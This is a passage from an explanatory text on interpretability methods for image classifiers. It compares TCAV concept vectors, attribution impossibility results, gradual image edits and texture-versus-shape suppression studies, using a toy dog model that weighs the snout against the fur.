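The TCAV score is the share of dog pictures for which the answer is yes. Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 50%. For zebras, the test removed a misleading result for "dotted" and kept "striped".

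A TCAV score measures how often a step towards a concept raises the model's score, not by how much. Suppose a layer of the toy model has one unit for mean(snout) and another for mean(fur). A step towards either concept always raises the model's score, so both get a TCAV score of 100%. The derivatives, 1 and 3, would rank the concepts correctly, but the standard TCAV score uses only their signs. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that includes their size.

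Even the derivatives can mislead because, like pixel gradients, they are zero when a feature is saturated. They also depend on how the layer represents each feature. For example, if a unit stored the sum of the fur pixels instead of their average, its derivative would be 0.0003.

Concept-level relevance measures contributions instead. It passes the output back through the network, as relevance propagation does, but stops at a hidden layer and adds up the relevance of the units that represent a concept. In the toy model's hidden layer, this gives 1 for the snout and 3 for the fur. The method separates the two features this cleanly only if different units represent them.

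Kim and colleagues' caption experiment is the closest test of concept vectors on compact and spread-out features. They made one concept vector from pictures of each class and another from captions, with all the other pixels shuffled. People reading heatmaps in the experiment did hardly better than guessing.

For cabs, the picture had a high TCAV score in all four networks, and all four performed well on pictures without captions. For cucumbers, the picture's score and the networks' performance without captions both rose as the captions in the training data became less reliable. So the TCAV scores matched the networks' behaviour when the heatmaps did not. But the experiment covered only a few classes, and captions and pictures differ in much more than size.

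Concept vectors can also miss a spread-out feature, as they did with the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study.

### What a concept vector represents

A vector labelled "fur" may represent something else. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe, collected pictures without horses that it misclassified as horses, and trained a second probe with those pictures as its "horse" examples. Across all the objects, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, although none of its training pictures showed the object.

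The probes were evidently relying on things that tend to appear with an object, such as grass around a horse. When the researchers put objects on random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fur has a similar problem because it usually appears on animals with eyes and snouts. If the comparison pictures contain few animals, a "fur" vector may partly represent snouts, and a high score for fur could then be partly due to the snout. Using close-ups of fur as the examples and including furless animals in the comparison pictures should reduce this overlap.

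How a probe is trained can also make it favour small or large parts. Ordinary probes for "car" responded to wheels and stretches of road. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained other probes to mark where the car was in a picture, and these responded more to shiny metal and other textures spread evenly over the car. This training counts every position equally, so a large surface probably helps more than a wheel. These probes worked better with random backgrounds, where their accuracy fell only from 63% to 59%, but they were much less accurate than ordinary probes on ordinary pictures. They also need outlines of the concept, which people can draw for fur but not for a property such as the greyness of a whole picture.

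## How can one test directly whether the fur matters more than the snout?

Adding up attributions, or assigning them to larger units, helps only if the attributions contain the information we want, and they may not. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a broad class of models, some of the most popular attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes. We can measure that response directly by changing the feature and running the model again.

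### When attributions are no better than guessing

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity condition requires that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both conditions.

The baseline must also lie outside the range of changes in question. With a black baseline, the theorem applies to making light fur slightly darker, but not to turning it black. Finally, the class of possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

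Under these conditions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the actual image, some model in the class has both. We can see how this works by changing the fur term of the toy model, where v is the average value of the fur pixels:

| Fur term | Fur's total attribution | Change in score if v falls from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3v | 3 | −0.3 |
| 3 × min(1, 2v) | 3 | 0 |
| 12v up to v = 0.5, then 9 − 6v | 3 | +0.6 |

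Integrated gradients give each fur pixel an attribution of 0.0003 in all three models, so the heatmaps are identical. Yet slightly darkening the fur lowers the score in the first model, has no effect in the second and raises the score in the third.

The formal result concerns any rule that uses only the attributions to decide whether a model responds to a feature. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it detects a response that exists, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly finds no response. In the worst case over all models in the class,

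specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a version for groups of features, so adding up the fur's pixels doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem allows attributions to predict the effect of removing the fur completely. If the fur turns black, all three models in the table lose 3 points, which is the fur's total attribution. But the loss and the total attribution can differ when features interact, as they do for a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs.

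Attributions might also work better on trained networks than in the worst case. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether attributions predicted the direction and strength of the network's response. Integrated gradients, Shapley values, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. The experiment doesn't show how well the summed attribution for a whole coat of fur would predict the response, since errors in single pixels might cancel out.

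Running the model repeatedly works, but the number of trials needed depends on the number of features. In one example, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 random trials detect over 90% of such responses, with no false alarms. For a single feature, their formula gives 92% after five trials. Testing the coat as one unit therefore takes few trials, whereas searching through all combinations of 10,000 fur pixels is infeasible.

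### Changing the fur colour step by step

*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026) reports the experiment for fur colour in cats and dogs. Penzel and Denzler used a vision-language model to sort photographs by whether the animal's fur was dark or light. They then trained one network on all the photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs.

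In Penzel and Denzler's 2025 preprint of the paper, the dark-cats network classified 94% of new pictures correctly when the colours matched its training, but only 46% when they were reversed. The dark-dogs network scored 93% and 48%. A network that used only colour would have been wrong about almost every reversed picture, so both networks must have used other features as well.

To measure the influence of colour on one picture, Penzel and Denzler gave it to an image-editing model with an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". A setting controls how closely the editing model follows the instruction. Raising it in small steps produced a series of pictures in which the fur gradually darkened. They ran the classifier on every picture in the series and calculated a score they call the expected property gradient magnitude:

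E[|∇ₓF|] = (1/N) · Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

Here Iₓ is the picture at step x of the edit, F is the classifier's output, ∇ₓF is the slope of the output at that step, and N is the number of pictures. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average.

For example, suppose the probability of "cat" over five pictures is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. Estimating each slope from the neighbouring pictures gives 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.16. With only two pictures, the score is the size of the difference between their outputs, much like a removal effect.

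Editing an image gradually can reveal effects that comparing only the first and last versions would miss. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a classifier that estimates age. Its estimate may rise as brown hair turns grey but fall again once the hair is completely white, because some young people dye their hair white.

Random fluctuations in the output also produce slopes, so Penzel and Denzler added a permutation test. They shuffled the outputs 10,000 times, recalculated the score each time, and checked whether the original score was unusual at a significance level of 0.01. Shuffling a smooth change tends to raise the score because it creates jumps. In the example above, the order 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 gives a score of 0.28. A systematic change can therefore have an unusually low score compared with its shuffled versions.

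Significance doesn't mean that an effect is large. For one picture of a light-furred dog, the results were:

| Network | Score for fur colour | Score for background lighting | Did the colour edit change the predicted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pictures | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

All six scores were significant. The fur-colour scores were nearly equal, although only two of the three networks changed their prediction. One reason may be that the score counts movement in both directions. According to the preprint, the edit had about 90 steps, so a score of 0.0099 implies a total movement of roughly 0.9. The first network's output never crossed 0.5, so it must have both risen and fallen. The networks differed more clearly when Penzel and Denzler averaged the scores over all the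 test pictures of dark cats: 0.0015 for the network trained on all pictures, 0.0047 for the dark-cats network and 0.0031 for the dark-dogs network.

### Comparing the edits with heatmaps

Penzel and Denzler then tested how well their score and six heatmap methods could predict whether a colour edit would change a network's output. A heatmap makes no such prediction by itself. They therefore computed one heatmap before the edit and another after it, and averaged the squared difference over all pixels. If the result exceeded a threshold, it counted as a prediction that the output would change. Every method, including their own score, got the threshold that gave it the highest accuracy. The test used 150 pictures per class:

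| Network | Property score | Best heatmap method | Worst heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pictures | 86.1% | 84.8% | 84.7% |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 84.3% | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 82.2% | 67.1% | 56.5% |

For both biased networks, occlusion was the best heatmap method and LIME was the worst. The results for the first network are probably uninformative, because if its output changed in only about 15% of cases, a method could reach 85% accuracy by always predicting no change.

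The large gap for the biased networks is less surprising given that the property score is calculated from the same outputs whose change it has to predict, while the heatmap methods have to infer that change from two maps. The comparison shows that direct measurement works better than inference from heatmaps, which is a good reason to measure, but the property score is based on more direct information.

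Squaring the differences may also disadvantage spread-out features. In the toy model, blacking out the snout changes 400 pixels of the heatmap by 0.0025 each, and the squares add up to 0.0025. Blacking out the fur changes 10,000 pixels by 0.0003 each, and the squares add up to 0.0009. By this measure, the heatmap changes nearly three times as much for the snout, although removing the fur has three times the effect on the score.

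This can't be the whole explanation, because heatmaps also did worse with a compact feature. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles, and a network can learn to treat them as a sign of a harmless mole. Penzel and Denzler gradually blended such patches into pictures of melanoma. Across four types of network, their score predicted whether the output would change with 93% to 96% accuracy, while the best heatmap method reached 78% to 80%.

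The preprint also shows heatmaps for the light-furred dog, many of which mark the head most strongly, even for the networks trained to depend on fur colour. This resembles the snout-fur problem, but a dog's head has fur too, and the networks may have used the colour there. Changing the colour of only the head, and then of only the body, would help to show whether they did.

Editing can only test a property that someone has already named, so it won't discover an unexpected shortcut. The editing model can also change the wrong thing. When Penzel and Denzler used it to change the brightness of the background and leave the fur alone, it sometimes altered mainly the animal, and in one case it replaced the animal. Someone therefore has to look at the edited pictures before trusting the score. For further background tests, Penzel and Denzler instead used a simple formula to darken or lighten the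 edges of the pictures.

The result also applies only to the network as it was when tested. In a separate experiment with an age classifier, the influence of hair colour on the network's output for one portrait rose and fell sharply during training, although the network classified the original portrait correctly throughout.

### Suppressing texture, shape or colour across a dataset

Researchers can weaken a property in every test picture, rather than editing a picture of one dog, and measure how much accuracy a network loses. This approach is relevant to a long-running debate about whether networks rely on texture, such as fur, or on shape.

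In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture, whereas people favour shape. Their test pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. The networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. A network that adds up evidence over the whole picture might choose the texture for that reason alone. The pictures also mixed texture with colour and fragments of shape.

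Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one property at a time in 800 pictures from 16 everyday categories. They cut the pictures into 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and converted pictures to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained:

| | 3 × 3 tiles | 6 × 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
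|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling the smaller tiles did by far the most damage, which Burgert and colleagues interpret as reliance on local shape. A snout is a good example of local shape. If we place the 20-pixel toy snout at random in a picture 224 pixels wide, it falls within a single tile about two thirds of the time in a 3 × 3 grid, but only a little over a quarter of the time in a 6 × 6 grid. Shuffling preserves the texture of fur inside the tiles. On average, these results suggest that the networks rely more on parts such as snouts than on texture.

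The comparison may underestimate the importance of texture, because the smoothing was milder than the shuffling. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling 6 × 6 tiles left about 18% of the shape. The tile borders themselves also lower the result. With an 8 × 8 grid, drawing only the borders onto intact pictures reduced the basic ResNet50's result to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling. Some of that loss may come from disrupted shape, since the lines interrupt contours.

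Averages also hide differences between classes. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog breed, was one of the outliers with unusually high reliance on texture. Reliance also varied with the type of picture, as networks for medical images depended more on colour and networks for aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. We therefore can't infer from a result for a whole dataset which feature a network used for a particular dog.

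A small loss in performance from greyscale could mean either that colour is useless or that shape and texture can replace it. Suppressing two properties at once helps distinguish these possibilities. Burgert and colleagues found that performance was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and almost gone when only colour remained. So colour contributed little in these networks even when neither shape nor texture could replace it.

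Moayeri and colleagues greyed out individual parts of objects, such as floppy ears and long snouts. For most combinations of part and network, accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point. They suggest that the parts people find informative are not very important to the networks. Redundancy could also explain this, because a network may still recognise a dog from its snout when its ears are greyed out.

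They also left out attributes that cover the whole object, such as "hairy", because painting them grey would have removed the entire animal. A test of fur against snout has to avoid this problem.

### A procedure for one dog

The following test compares the two features in a single picture, and one would repeat it on many pictures:

1. Outline the snout and the coat so that they don't overlap, and record the class score for the original picture.
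2. Remove the whole snout, then the whole coat, then both together, and record the score each time.
3. Repeat the removals with several fill-ins, such as black, grey, a blurred copy and the region's average colour.
4. Cover background areas of the same size and shape as the snout and the coat, to measure how much damage the covering itself does.
5. Lighten or darken both features by the same amount per pixel, to separate the model's response from the picture's contrast.
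6. Compare the removal effects with the heatmap's regional totals and with its brightness.

With three fill-ins, steps 1 to 4 take 16 runs of the model per picture: one for the original, nine for the removals and six for the background areas.

Removing both features together matters because of redundancy. Consider a variant of the toy model in which either feature is enough:

score = 4 × min(1, mean(snout) + mean(fur))

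| What we black out | Score, original toy model | Score, either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Snout | 3 | 4 |
| Fur | 1 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the original model, removing the snout lowers the score by 1, removing the fur lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 4. The separate effects add up to the joint effect, so the features don't interact, and the fur matters three times as much as the snout. In the variant, removing either feature alone has no effect, which wrongly suggests that the model uses neither. Removing both shows that together they supply the whole score. Since either one alone gives 4, neither matters more.

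With only two features and one fill-in, single removals can hide how much the features matter, but they can't reverse their order. A third feature can. Suppose the background is grass, the model accepts it as a substitute for fur, and the score is

mean(snout) + 3 × max(mean(fur), mean(grass))

Removing the snout lowers the score from 4 to 3, but removing the fur changes nothing. This makes the snout look more important, although the fur would supply 3 points if there were no grass. Removing both features still leaves a score of 3, which is a warning that something else may be contributing. Blacking out the grass as well lowers the score to 0. If we black out only the grass and then test each feature again, removing the snout lowers the score by 1 and removing the fur lowers it by 3.

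**Fill-ins and contrast.** The choice of fill-in can also reverse the order. Take the toy dog with a white snout (value 1) and dark fur (value 0.2), which has a score of 1.6:

| New value of the pixels | Change in score, snout | Change in score, fur |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| White (1) | 0 | +2.4 |
| 0.1 darker than before | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Filling a region with black measures what its feature adds compared with a black region. By this measure the snout matters more, because the fill-in changes each snout pixel by 1 and each fur pixel by only 0.2. Changing both by the same amount measures how strongly the model responds to each feature, and the fur then has three times the effect of the snout.

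Filling a real coat with the average colour leaves most of its colour in place, so one should also change the colour gradually to test whether the network depends on it.

A large artificial patch can disturb a network even when it hides nothing useful. If covering a piece of background as large as the coat lowers the score by 0.5, up to 0.5 of the coat's apparent effect may come from the patch itself. Covering only a snout-sized piece of fur is not a suitable control here, because it measures evidence per unit of area rather than the coat's total effect.

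**Heatmap.** At least one fill-in should match the heatmap's baseline. Otherwise, the regional totals and the removal effects refer to different comparisons. Using integrated gradients with a black baseline, the two versions of the all-white toy dog give:

| | Original toy model | Either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effects, snout and fur | 1 and 3 | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 4 | 4 |
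| Regional totals, snout and fur | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Brightness of a snout pixel relative to a fur pixel | 8.3 times | 25 times |

In the original model, the totals match the removal effects, so only the brightness is misleading. In the variant, the totals correctly split the joint effect equally, but the snout looks even brighter than in the original model. A plain gradient map of the variant would be blank because the score is saturated.

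Suppose removing the snout lowers a trained network's score by 1 point, removing the coat lowers it by 3 and removing both lowers it by 4, but the heatmap's total for the coat is only 0.5. The error would then come from the attribution method rather than from the reader's interpretation of the heatmap.
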